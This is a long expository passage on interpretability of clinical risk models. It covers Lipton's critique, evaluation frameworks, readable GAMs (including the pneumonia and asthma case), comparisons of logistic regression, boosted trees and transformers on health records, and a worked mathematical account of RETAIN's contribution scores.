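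Even a faithful explanation can have limits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the Rashomon problem, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. The paper is about language models, but the problem is general. Two heart-failure models with the same accuracy could rely on different codes. A faithful explanation of one would then be false of the other, and neither explanation would by itself be a discovery about heart failure.

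### Are humans any more transparent?

Some critics reject the demand for interpretability. They argue that patients trust doctors even though doctors can't inspect their own brains, so we shouldn't ask more of a machine.

Lipton doesn't accept the claim that humans cannot explain their actions, either. He points out that every speaker at the symposium could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected that to lead to a trip to California. And almost everyone who makes this claim still asks other people for reasons. People do lie, and their explanations are often incomplete. Lipton also concedes that humans are not transparent in any of his three senses, and that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

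Humans can refer to their knowledge of how the world works. A cardiologist who suspects heart failure can say how a weak heart leads to fluid in the lungs and which test result would change her mind. A linear model, by contrast, is simple enough to inspect, but its weights do not explain what in the body causes the predicted outcome. The comparison with humans therefore shows that "interpretable" has at least two meanings, and it gives no reason to stop demanding either kind of interpretability.

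### Answers to Lipton

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give perhaps the most influential constructive answer in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They agree that researchers have relied on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge interpretability. Unlike Lipton, they keep one broad definition of interpretability, the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and ask how to test it.

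Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need explanations when the problem given to the machine is incomplete, which is different from uncertainty. A small training set makes predictions uncertain, but statisticians can estimate by how much. If developers design a system to control cholesterol and forget that patients may not take the pills, no margin of error will reveal the omission, but a doctor reading an explanation might notice it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think no explanation is necessary where mistakes have no serious consequences or where long experience has shown that a system works, and they give sorting postal codes and avoiding aircraft collisions as examples.

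They describe three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real experts and real tasks. Doctors diagnose patients with the explanation, and researchers measure whether they do better, for example by catching more errors. An important comparison is with explanations written by other people.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with lay participants. Researchers might show people an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output, or ask what would have to change for the output to be different.
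- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs the model uses. This makes sense mainly after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in matters.

The evaluation must match the claim. A team that says its explanations help cardiologists can't support this by counting the codes in each explanation. By this standard, the clinicians' ratings from Pavia and the two American health systems are weak evidence of usefulness. The participants were real clinicians, but the ratings recorded what they thought of the explanations, not whether their decisions improved. The framework also doesn't answer Lipton's question, since a team must still know its aim before it can define improvement.

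Few researchers seem to have followed the advice. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could confirm tests of explanations on people in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because they searched for human studies only by certain phrases in titles and abstracts, and an earlier review of 300 conference papers, which they cite, found that one in five included users. Even the studies with people were often poor. Many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

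Newer definitions include the details that Lipton found missing. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a particular language, for a particular audience and purpose. A model counts as explainable only if it has an explanation that is accurate, understandable to the audience and sufficient for the purpose. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) also requires the information to be provably correct and to contribute measurably to understanding. In software engineering, *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) similarly asks developers to specify who needs an explanation, in which context and how someone will verify it. For a heart-failure model, a requirement might read: "Family doctors with two minutes per patient can name the three entries that raised the risk most, and deleting those entries lowers the predicted risk." A tester could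 show that a system fails this requirement, which would be impossible if it said only that "the model shall be interpretable".

The philosopher Krishnan, another critic of interpretability, distinguishes causal explanations of a prediction from justificatory ones, according to *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (2025). A causal explanation of a 24% risk might list the entries that raised it. A justificatory explanation would give reasons to believe it, such as the model's record with similar patients. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that research on explainable AI rarely makes this distinction and often leaves the aims of post-hoc methods under-specified.

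The philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring give the fullest recent defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025). They argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning, just as scientific models are useful despite being literally false. It may help a doctor predict how the output would change with the input, or justify a decision to a patient. They cite an experiment on chest X-rays, rather than medical records, in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted regions of the image than when they used the opaque system alone. With the highlighting, the radiologists were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

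This is compatible with Lipton's view. He accepted that post-hoc explanations can be useful and asked only for a stated objective and evidence, and the X-ray experiment provides both for one task. Hatherley and colleagues go further and ask why critics hold these explanations to a higher standard than human ones, which are also often biased. One reason is that a doctor can question a colleague and learn what would change the colleague's mind.

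Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about his own role. His stated reason may be a good one, but finding the money wouldn't change his decision. An unfaithful explanation of a risk score has the same defect. It might attribute the score to a diabetes code that the model barely used. If a doctor then finds that the code is a mistake and deletes it, the score will hardly change.

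In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that the field still meets scepticism and even dismissal, although its successes are multiplying. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, respond to such doubts with a stricter test of success: an insight into a model should lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, with evidence that those decisions help. They would compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives as well as with each other. In a clinic, the obvious alternative is the risk score alone. If doctors decide equally well with only the score, the explanation has not helped their decisions, however faithful it is. Orgad and colleagues argue for a position rather than report new experiments, and they accept that exploratory research has value before anyone can use it. Still, their test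 seems right for a system that doctors will use on patients.

### A test for each aim

The aims call for different tests, and several of these need no explanation at all. For a model that predicts heart failure from medical records, they could be:

| Aim | What someone wants to know | Test that would show the aim met |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, as confidence in accuracy | How often is the model right about our patients? | Compare predictions with later outcomes in the same clinics, checking both ranking and calibration |
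| Trust, as comfort | Do doctors feel at ease with the model? | Ask them before and after they see the explanation; the answers measure comfort only |
| Trust, as handing over control | Does the model fail where doctors would succeed? | Have doctors and the model judge the same patients, and count the model's errors on patients the doctors got right |
| Causality | Would changing this factor prevent heart failure? | Change the factor in an experiment, ideally a randomised trial, and measure how many people develop the disease |
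| Transferability | Will the model work elsewhere, or next year? | Test it on patients from other hospitals and later periods, and again after doctors begin to act on its predictions |
| Informativeness | Does the explanation add anything to the score? | Give some doctors the score alone and others the score with the explanation, and compare the quality of their decisions |
| Fair and ethical decisions | Does the model treat groups of patients acceptably? | Agree on a definition of fairness, compare errors and calibration between groups, and check whether doctors miss the diagnosis more often in some groups |

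## Choosing between a simple readable model and a deep one

Once a team knows what its explanations are for, it must either build a model that people can read directly, which serves as its own explanation, or train a deep network and explain its predictions afterwards. A readable model needs people who can turn patient records into sensible inputs. A deep network usually needs data from far more patients, and someone has to check its explanations. Whether the readable model is less accurate depends a good deal on the data, though many researchers assume it will be.

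### The readable options

The simplest readable model is a short score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a scoring system as a linear model with few inputs and whole-number weights, called points. One of her examples predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It has five yes-or-no items, four worth one point and one worth minus one. The predicted risk is 26.9% for a total of 0 and 73.1% for a total of 2. An algorithm chose the items and points from data, but doctors have written hundreds of similar scores by hand. The GWTG-HF score uses seven components to estimate the risk of death in hospital patients with heart failure, according to *Feature-token clinical transformer for 24-h landmark mortality risk stratification*.

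Logistic regression can take many more inputs, but a single weight suits some of them badly. For instance, an extra year of age raises the total by the same amount at 30 as at 80. Statisticians can work around this by splitting age into ranges, each with its own weight, but someone has to choose the ranges.

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve that it learns from the data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write it as

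g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is the outcome, 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts this probability into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The x's are the patient's measurements, each f is a curve, and β₀ is a constant. To work out a patient's risk, a reader finds the height of each curve at the patient's value, adds the heights to the constant and converts the total back into a probability. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

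Caruana and colleagues fitted such a model to pneumonia patients. Its curve for age is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50. It rises slowly until 66 and then faster, crosses zero at about 70, reaches 0.20 at 82 and 0.35 at 86, and then levels off. Suppose the values from a patient's other curves add up to zero and the constant is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Adding the value for age gives log-odds of −2.47 at 45, a risk of 7.8%, and −1.85 at 86, a risk of 13.6%.

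The curve also has small jumps at ages 67 and 86, though it is easy to invent explanations for bumps in a curve like this. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, but Caruana and colleagues admit that it could be an artefact.

The full model, a GA2M, adds ten terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. One pair is age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk, so the age curve alone would mislead a doctor about these patients.

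Curves can also reveal faults in the data. The heart rate curve showed no detail between 40 and 120 beats a minute, so the researchers checked the data and found no patients recorded in that range, apparently because hospital staff had entered every normal rate as 0.

### How asthma came to look protective

The pneumonia data came from a large project in the mid-1990s, which was also the source of Lipton's example of a model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

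Another method in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read it. One of the rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma actually raises the risk, but the pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which made them less likely to die.

The model had learned the risk of death for asthma patients who get intensive care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know their risk at home. In a hypothetical example, 5% of these patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and the hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk above 8%. The model predicts a 5% risk, which is correct for the patients in its training data, so the hospital sends the next asthma patients home, where 20% of them die.

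A test on other patients from the same hospitals would even reward the asthma rule, because those patients had received intensive care too.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, but Caruana and colleagues describe no test of the networks that confirmed this. The team knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without that input, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look like low-risk patients. The team therefore rejected the networks and used logistic regression. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

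Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their GA2M to 14,199 patients from the project, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw any of these terms in the model.

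Deleting the asthma term only partly fixes the model. The model then gives an asthma patient the same risk as an otherwise similar patient without asthma, which is still too low if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. The data cannot show how much risk to add, because most of the asthma patients went to intensive care.

Someone also had to look at the rule and know that it was wrong. A doctor could test a neural network for the same fault by switching the asthma entry on and off and comparing the predictions, but she would have to think of asthma first. With a readable model, she can see every term, including those nobody thought to ask about.

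That advantage shrinks as the model grows. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for readmission to hospital within 30 days, with more than 4,000 terms. These were too many for anyone to review, so the team sorted them by how much each added to an individual patient's risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms were counts of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three. Together they add about 1.1 to the log-odds, which triples the odds of readmission. An additive model can also use counts over different periods to take time into account, but someone has to design those counts.

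### The older evidence on accuracy

In both of these studies, the readable GA2M predicted about as well as boosted trees. Boosted trees are a large collection of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and there are too many for a person to read. For pneumonia, the GA2M reached an AUC of 0.858, boosted trees 0.849 and logistic regression 0.843. For readmission, the GA2M and boosted trees both reached 0.78, and logistic regression 0.75. The comparison did not include a deep network.

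Rudin argues that complex models often do no better than simple ones when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more by reading its results, finding errors in the data and starting again.

Rudin also objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. The simpler model must sometimes differ from the black box, because otherwise it could replace it. If it correctly explains 90% of predictions, a user cannot tell whether a given prediction is among the other 10%. For some high-stakes decisions, she therefore proposes banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are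 on the same task.

The weaker proposal is hard to object to, but the stronger one depends on what "meaningful inputs" requires. A medical record is structured data, but a linear model can make little use of "a hypertension code at the third of seventeen visits" until someone turns it into an input such as "years since the first hypertension diagnosis". Rudin accepts that readable models can take considerable effort and expertise, and thinks high-stakes decisions justify it. She also writes that she has never met a high-stakes application that needed a black box, though this is one researcher's experience, even if it is broad.

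*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 medical studies from 2016 and 2017, with 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning seemed better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85. The most common problem was how teams tested their models. Some, for example, chose a model's settings using all their patients, including those they later tested it on.

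The review is good evidence about models that use small tables of measurements. Its median study had 1,250 patients and 19 inputs, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used only one hidden layer. It therefore provides very little evidence about deep networks that read long medical records.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most of the deep models in recent comparisons are transformers. A transformer uses attention to update the vector for each code with information from the other codes, and repeats this over several layers, instead of carrying a hidden state from visit to visit. Developers often pre-train it on a huge collection of records without outcome labels, for instance by training it to fill in hidden codes. They then use labelled patients to adapt it to a particular prediction. A foundation model is one that is pre-trained once and reused for many tasks.

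On small datasets, simple models can still compete with deep ones. EHRSHOT is a public collection of records from 6,739 Stanford patients. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces EHRSHOT results in which the transformer CLMBR best predicted hospital outcomes such as admission to intensive care, but logistic regression had the highest average AUC for new diagnoses. Some of these diagnoses are rare, which makes their scores unstable. For example, CLMBR's AUC for coeliac disease is 0.56 in these results and 0.70 in another paper's test on the same dataset.

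Better inputs can also reverse the result. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) merged EHRSHOT's diagnosis and drug codes into 388 categories and counted each category twice, once for the past year and once for everything earlier. When they used each patient's earliest label, models based on these counts had the best AUC on five of eight tasks. CLMBR had the best AUC on none, including the three hospital outcomes where it had led in the other table.

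This result supports Rudin's point about careful inputs, but it is not evidence for readable models, because the counts went into boosted trees and a pre-trained network for tables, both of which are opaque. Gao and colleagues had to use SHAP to explain the trees. Recent studies have mostly compared deep models with logistic regression and boosted trees, so it is still unclear how well a carefully built GAM would do.

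Transformers do better with much more data. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, pre-trained a transformer called BERT-LER on about half of a 75-million-patient database and tested it on asthma patients from the other half. It came first on all three asthma tasks, with boosted trees second:

| Task (AUC) | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Pre-trained transformer |
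|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outcomes, average (*CEHR-XGPT*) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| New diagnoses, average (*CEHR-XGPT*) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Loss of asthma control (Du and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Type of asthma outcome, three classes (Du and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Asthma exacerbation (Du and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Du and colleagues also tested RETAIN, a network designed for readability that had outperformed logistic regression on the Sutter data. Its AUCs in their tests were 0.59, 0.54 and 0.65. It was less accurate than BERT-LER and no better on any task than logistic regression, the simplest readable model. The comparison with BERT-LER is somewhat uneven, since RETAIN has no pre-training stage and most of the team work for Sanofi, the drug company that developed BERT-LER.

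A model's input data can matter more than its depth. Another pre-trained transformer in the same study, which was given only diagnoses and demographic details, did worse than boosted trees with access to drugs and laboratory results. *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control* (2025) reports a similar result from an Irish hospital, where most transformers beat boosted trees but one that used only diagnosis codes did badly.

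A small gain in AUC can mean that a model catches many more cases. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), the best AUC for breast cancer was 0.90 with boosted trees and 0.93 with a foundation model of 2.4 billion parameters. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of people without the disease, boosted trees caught about 20% of cases and the foundation model caught 38%. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) reports that the foundation model MOTOR predicted several cancers better three years ahead than boosted trees did one year ahead.

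In other studies, the more complex model gains little or nothing. *Machine learning model for predicting improvement in left ventricular systolic function* used measurements from a single point in time to predict whether the heart's pumping would recover in patients with heart failure. On 1,312 patients from outside the development data, boosted trees scored 0.702 and logistic regression 0.696, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

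The gain from a deep model can vary between outcomes, even in the same patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) compared a transformer, which processed laboratory results as a sequence, with logistic regression and boosted trees, which did not. The transformer's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of the better simpler model for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone-marrow disorders, but no higher for kidney disease.

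Pre-training helps most when labelled patients are scarce. In *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) pre-trained transformers on records from a sample of 2.3 million patients and adapted them to predict two diseases and two new prescriptions. For each task, the best transformer had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than boosted trees. But the team deliberately used at most 1,000 labelled patients per task, and the trees learned from 1,932 inputs without pre-training. A hospital with 100,000 labelled patients might see a much smaller difference.

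*A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared six foundation models with ordinary supervised models on 14 tasks, varying the number of labels. The best foundation models usually ranked patients better when labels were few, and their lead often shrank as the number approached 100,000. They gained little on conditions affecting fewer than 1% of patients, perhaps because they had learned little about such rare events in pre-training. With few labels, their predicted risks were less well calibrated than those of the best ordinary model. A foundation model pre-trained at Stanford did worse on Columbia's patients than an ordinary model trained at Columbia.

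### What explanations the current deep models offer

Transformers now dominate research on foundation models for patient records, but much clinical prediction still relies on older methods. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, found that boosted trees were the main method in 44 studies and deep learning in six.

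Some transformer developers have used attention scores to identify important codes. Du and colleagues object that these scores do not connect a code to the patient's outcome. They use integrated gradients instead, a post-hoc method that gives every code in the record a positive or negative share of the prediction. It starts from an empty baseline, in which all the numbers representing the record are zero, and moves in small steps towards the real record. At each step it measures how sensitive the prediction is to each number. For number i,

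IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over the steps)

where x′ᵢ is its baseline value, xᵢ its real value and F the model's prediction. Adding up the results for all the numbers that represent a code gives that code's share.

For loss of asthma control, the codes with the largest shares included asthma severity and frequent use of quick-relief inhalers, both known risk factors. This makes the explanations plausible, but a method that only listed well-known risk factors would look just as plausible. The shares can also be hard to read because the same inhaler appears under several codes, so its influence is divided among them.

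Another of their results resembles the pneumonia case. When Du and colleagues hid the values of laboratory tests and kept only the record that each test was done, the AUC for loss of control barely changed, from 0.682 to 0.676. Doctors order some tests mainly for hospital inpatients, so a recorded test may raise the predicted risk because the patient was in hospital, whatever the result. Du and colleagues warn about this.

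Language models offer a different kind of explanation. Gao and colleagues used one to write a short summary of a patient's record, and a second model made the prediction from that summary. For one patient, the summary gave a moderate risk of pancreatic cancer and cited a blocked bile duct. A doctor can check the summary against the record, and the prediction is based on nothing else. But the doctor cannot see why the first model included some facts and left others out, or how the second one weighed them.

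### Which conditions favour which model

A team with a few thousand patients and a few dozen measurements for each should probably start with logistic regression or a GAM, or with a short score if staff have to calculate the risk at the bedside. A deep model is worth trying when the team has hundreds of thousands of long records. A team with few labelled patients might still gain from a foundation model, provided the disease isn't very rare and the team can test it on its own patients before relying on it.

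The order of events is a reason to choose a deep model only if it carries information that simpler inputs miss. A team can check this with little effort by giving a simple model separate event counts for the last three months, the last year and everything before. If a recurrent network or transformer still predicts clearly better, the finer order of events may matter; otherwise, the team has little reason to accept a model that nobody can read.

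If a deep model performs better, the team should measure the gain against the best readable model it can build, at the threshold the clinic will use. An improvement of 0.006 in AUC rarely justifies an opaque model. Finding nearly twice as many cancers with the same number of false alarms may well justify one, because choosing a weaker model for its readability harms the patients whose cancers it misses.

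Finally, the choice depends on how much harm an unnoticed fault in the model could do. If a low score means a patient goes home without treatment, as in the pneumonia project, such a fault can kill people, so there is a strong case for a model whose terms doctors can review. The danger is smaller if a high score only adds a heart scan and a low score leaves ordinary care unchanged.

A team that chooses the deep model can still fit a GAM to the same patient data and ask doctors to read its curves. The 1990s researchers found the asthma problem in much the same way, when a less accurate but readable model led them to suspect the networks. If a curve looks strange, the team knows what to test first in the deep model. Curves that look reasonable don't prove the deep model is safe, because it may have learned patterns that the GAM missed.

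## Building a recurrent model whose score can be taken apart: RETAIN

A deep model can also be designed so that part of it stays readable, and RETAIN is an early and influential attempt to do this for medical records. Choi and colleagues used recurrent networks only to compute weights for each part of the record. The model combines these weights with the codes through multiplication and addition, so a reader can split the final score exactly into one contribution for each code at each visit. Interpreting a contribution is harder, because its size depends on weights from two opaque networks.

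### From codes to a risk in five steps

Take a patient with three visits, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the binary vectors of codes, with x₃ the latest. RETAIN first turns each visit into a shorter list of ordinary numbers, called an embedding:

vⱼ = E xⱼ

E is a learned table with one column of numbers per code. In the heart-failure model, each column had 128 numbers. Because xⱼ contains only zeros and ones, multiplying E by xⱼ adds up the columns of the codes that staff entered at visit j. A code always adds the same column, whatever else is in the record.

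In the second step, a recurrent network reads the embeddings backwards, from the latest visit to the earliest, and produces a hidden state gⱼ at each one. The model turns each hidden state into a score eⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one:

(g₃, g₂, g₁) = RNN-α(v₃, v₂, v₁)

eⱼ = u · gⱼ + a

(α₁, α₂, α₃) = softmax(e₁, e₂, e₃)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. Each visit gets a single weight, αⱼ.

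A second recurrent network also reads the visits backwards, but produces a whole list of weights for each visit:

(h₃, h₂, h₁) = RNN-β(v₃, v₂, v₁)

βⱼ = tanh(B hⱼ + d)

The list βⱼ has one weight for each position in the embedding. Since tanh gives values between −1 and 1, a weight can shrink the number in its position, cancel it or reverse its sign. Every medical code has a number in every position, so the weights don't pick out individual codes. Choi and colleagues call them variable-level weights, which is easy to misread. *RePrompT* (2026), a later system that reuses RETAIN, mistakenly describes them as highlighting individual codes.

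The fourth step applies both sets of weights and adds up the visits. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number without adding:

c = α₁(β₁ ⊙ v₁) + α₂(β₂ ⊙ v₂) + α₃(β₃ ⊙ v₃)

Finally, the model takes a weighted sum of the numbers in c, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability, as logistic regression does:

s = w · c + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training adjusts E, both networks and the output weights w together, using the patients' outcomes as labels, with no labels for which visits or codes should matter.

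### Why only the weights are recurrent

RETAIN applies its attention weights to the visit embeddings, each computed only from that visit's codes. Ordinary attention applies them to hidden states, which already combine information from several visits. In RETAIN, the order of visits affects the prediction only through α and β.

The two networks read the visits backwards so that the score and β they give a visit can depend on what happened after it. For example, they can give a hypertension entry from March more weight because a heart valve entry followed in September. If they read forwards, they would process the first visit before any other and give it the same score and the same β at every later prediction.

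Because the networks read the latest visit first, its β depends only on its own codes. Earlier visits can change its α, but this scales all the visit's contributions by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. A cardiologist might give a new valve diagnosis more weight relative to that day's other entries if the patient has a long history of heart trouble, but RETAIN cannot represent that difference within the latest visit.

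Choi and colleagues also compare the backward reading to how a doctor starts with the present and works back, so recent visits are likely to get more attention. A reviewer of the submitted draft questioned this assumption because the risk of complications from diabetes depends on when the disease began, not on its latest mention. But the design does not force the model to favour recent visits. *No Black Box Anymore* (2025) plots RETAIN's average visit weights over eight time steps in a study of progression to kidney failure. The weights were moderate at the first step, lower in the middle and highest at the last two. They rose more steeply towards the end in patients whose kidneys later failed.

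The basic version of RETAIN uses the order of the visits but not their dates, so it treats two visits a day apart the same as two visits a year apart. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues report that giving both networks the logarithm of the number of days since the first visit raised the AUC by 0.003. RetainEX, the modified network in RetainVis, also uses the time between visits.

### Splitting the score into contributions

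The formula for a contribution follows from the last two steps. Putting the sum for c into the formula for s gives

s = b + Σⱼ αⱼ w · (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ)

where Σⱼ means adding up over the visits. Each embedding is itself a sum over codes, vⱼ = Σₖ xⱼₖ Eₖ, where Eₖ is the column for code k, and xⱼₖ is 1 if staff entered that code at visit j and 0 if they did not. Everything outside the two networks is multiplication and addition, so the sum over codes can move to the front:

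s = b + Σⱼ Σₖ ωⱼₖ

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ × [w · (βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ)] × xⱼₖ

ωⱼₖ is the contribution score of code k at visit j. The contributions and the constant b add up exactly to s. A code that was not entered contributes zero.

The same approach fails for the plain recurrent network because its codes pass through nested tanh functions. RETAIN also has tanh functions, but they only affect the weights α and β, which are held fixed in the formula.

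### A worked example

An invented model has only three codes and embeddings of two numbers: (1, 0.5) for hypertension, (2, 1) for valve disease and (0.2, −0.4) for a skin disorder. The output weights are (1, 0.5) and the constant is −2. A patient has two visits:

- At the older visit, staff entered skin disorder and hypertension. The networks give it an α of 0.25 and a β of (0.4, 0.2).
- At the recent visit, they entered valve disease and hypertension. It gets an α of 0.75 and a β of (0.8, 0.6).

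The contributions are:

| Visit | Code | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Skin disorder | 0.25 × (1 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.4)) | 0.01 |
| Older | Hypertension | 0.25 × (1 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) | 0.1125 |
| Recent | Valve disease | 0.75 × (1 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1) | 1.425 |
| Recent | Hypertension | 0.75 × (1 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5) | 0.7125 |

They add up to 2.26. With the constant, the score is 0.26, which corresponds to a risk of 56%. A patient with no codes would have a score of −2 and a risk of 12%.

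Hypertension contributes more than six times as much at the recent visit as at the older one, although the code and its embedding are the same. In logistic regression, each hypertension entry would have added the same amount.

The contributions are on the log-odds scale, not in percentage points of risk. The valve entry's contribution of 1.425 multiplies the odds of heart failure by about 4.2, but the resulting change in risk depends on the rest of the score.

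### Deleting a code

Suppose the valve disease entry turns out to be a mistake. A doctor who has seen the table might subtract the entry's contribution. That would lower the score from 0.26 to −1.165 and the risk from 56% to 24%.

But if someone deletes the code and runs the model again, the result can be quite different. The recent visit has a different embedding, so both networks receive different input and compute new weights. Suppose the recent β becomes (0.2, 0.1) and, to keep the example simple, the other weights stay the same. Hypertension at the recent visit now contributes 0.75 × (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.17, down from 0.7125. The score is −1.71 and the risk is 15%.

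Deleting the entry lowered the score by 1.97. Of this, 1.425 was the valve entry's own contribution. The other 0.54 came from hypertension, which counted for less once the valve code had gone. In general:

drop in score = contribution of the deleted code + total drop in the contributions of the remaining codes

The second part can be negative. If the recent β had risen to (0.9, 0.8), hypertension would have contributed more than before, and the risk would have been 26%. The list of contributions doesn't show which of these will happen or how large the change will be, so a reader has to run the model on the edited record to find out.

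A contribution is therefore the part of this patient's score that passes through one code, with the weights fixed at the values the model computed for the whole record. The calculation is exact, but it does not show what the model would predict without the code, let alone what would happen to the patient if the condition went away.

In the example, much of the 0.7125 for hypertension depended on valve disease being in the same visit, but RETAIN's display would show all of it as hypertension's contribution. One reviewer asked how the model could identify such interactions, which are common in medicine. RETAIN's networks can use them to make predictions, but the contributions don't show them. *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) makes a similar criticism of later attention models such as StageNet, in which the links between features stay inside the hidden states of recurrent networks.

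A code's contribution also depends on the patient's other visits, even unrelated ones, because the α weights must sum to one. Suppose the patient had a third, older visit with the same attention score as the recent one. The recent visit's α would fall from 0.75 to about 0.43, and the valve entry's contribution from 1.425 to 0.81, though nothing about the valve had changed. When a doctor compares the contributions of valve disease in two patients, part of the difference may come from how many other visits each patient made.

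The visit weights are even less informative alone. Choi and colleagues write that the largest α identifies the visits that contribute most. After the deletion above, the recent visit has three times the α of the older one, but its codes contribute only about 0.17, compared with 0.12 for the older visit. Another reviewer pointed out that multiplying α and dividing β by the same number doesn't change the prediction. The softmax limits this rescaling by requiring the α weights to sum to one, but doesn't prevent it. In the example, α weights of 0.2 and 0.8 with β lists of (0.5, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.5625) would give the same four contributions. A display should therefore show contributions rather than α.

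### Which kind of transparency RETAIN has

In Lipton's terms, RETAIN is partly decomposable. Its inputs are recognisable codes, and its last step is a sum in which each term belongs to one code at one visit. The rest doesn't meet his requirement that every part make sense by itself. Nobody has given a meaning to the 128 dimensions of the embedding, and the networks that compute the weights are as hard to interpret as any other recurrent network.

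The model is not simulatable. If both networks are gated recurrent units of the size Choi and colleagues chose, it has roughly 290,000 parameters, far too many to work through by hand. It is also not algorithmically transparent, because training is not guaranteed to reach a single best solution. Two training runs could produce models with the same accuracy but different contributions.

RETAIN also lacks the fixed terms that let a doctor review a generalized additive model in advance. For example, it computes the contribution of valve disease separately for each record. An expert looking for a fault like the asthma rule would have to collect contributions from many patients, and couldn't correct the fault by changing one number.

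RETAIN's breakdown of a score comes from the model's own calculation, whereas a method such as SHAP adds one afterwards. The breakdown matches the final sum by construction, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the weights. Whether it faithfully explains the prediction is therefore part of a wider dispute over attention.

### The heart failure experiment

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on the Sutter Health cohort of 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 controls. *Using recurrent neural network models for early detection of heart failure onset*, by Choi, Schuetz and colleagues, reports the same numbers and describes its cohort as primary care patients from May 2000 to May 2013. The two papers probably analyze the same cohort, so neither is an independent check of the other.

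The comparison included models that differ from RETAIN by one or two design choices:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on code counts | 0.7900 |
| Simple neural network with one hidden layer, on the same counts | 0.8256 |
| Recurrent network for the visits, with attention weights from a simple network | 0.8624 |
| RETAIN | 0.8705 |
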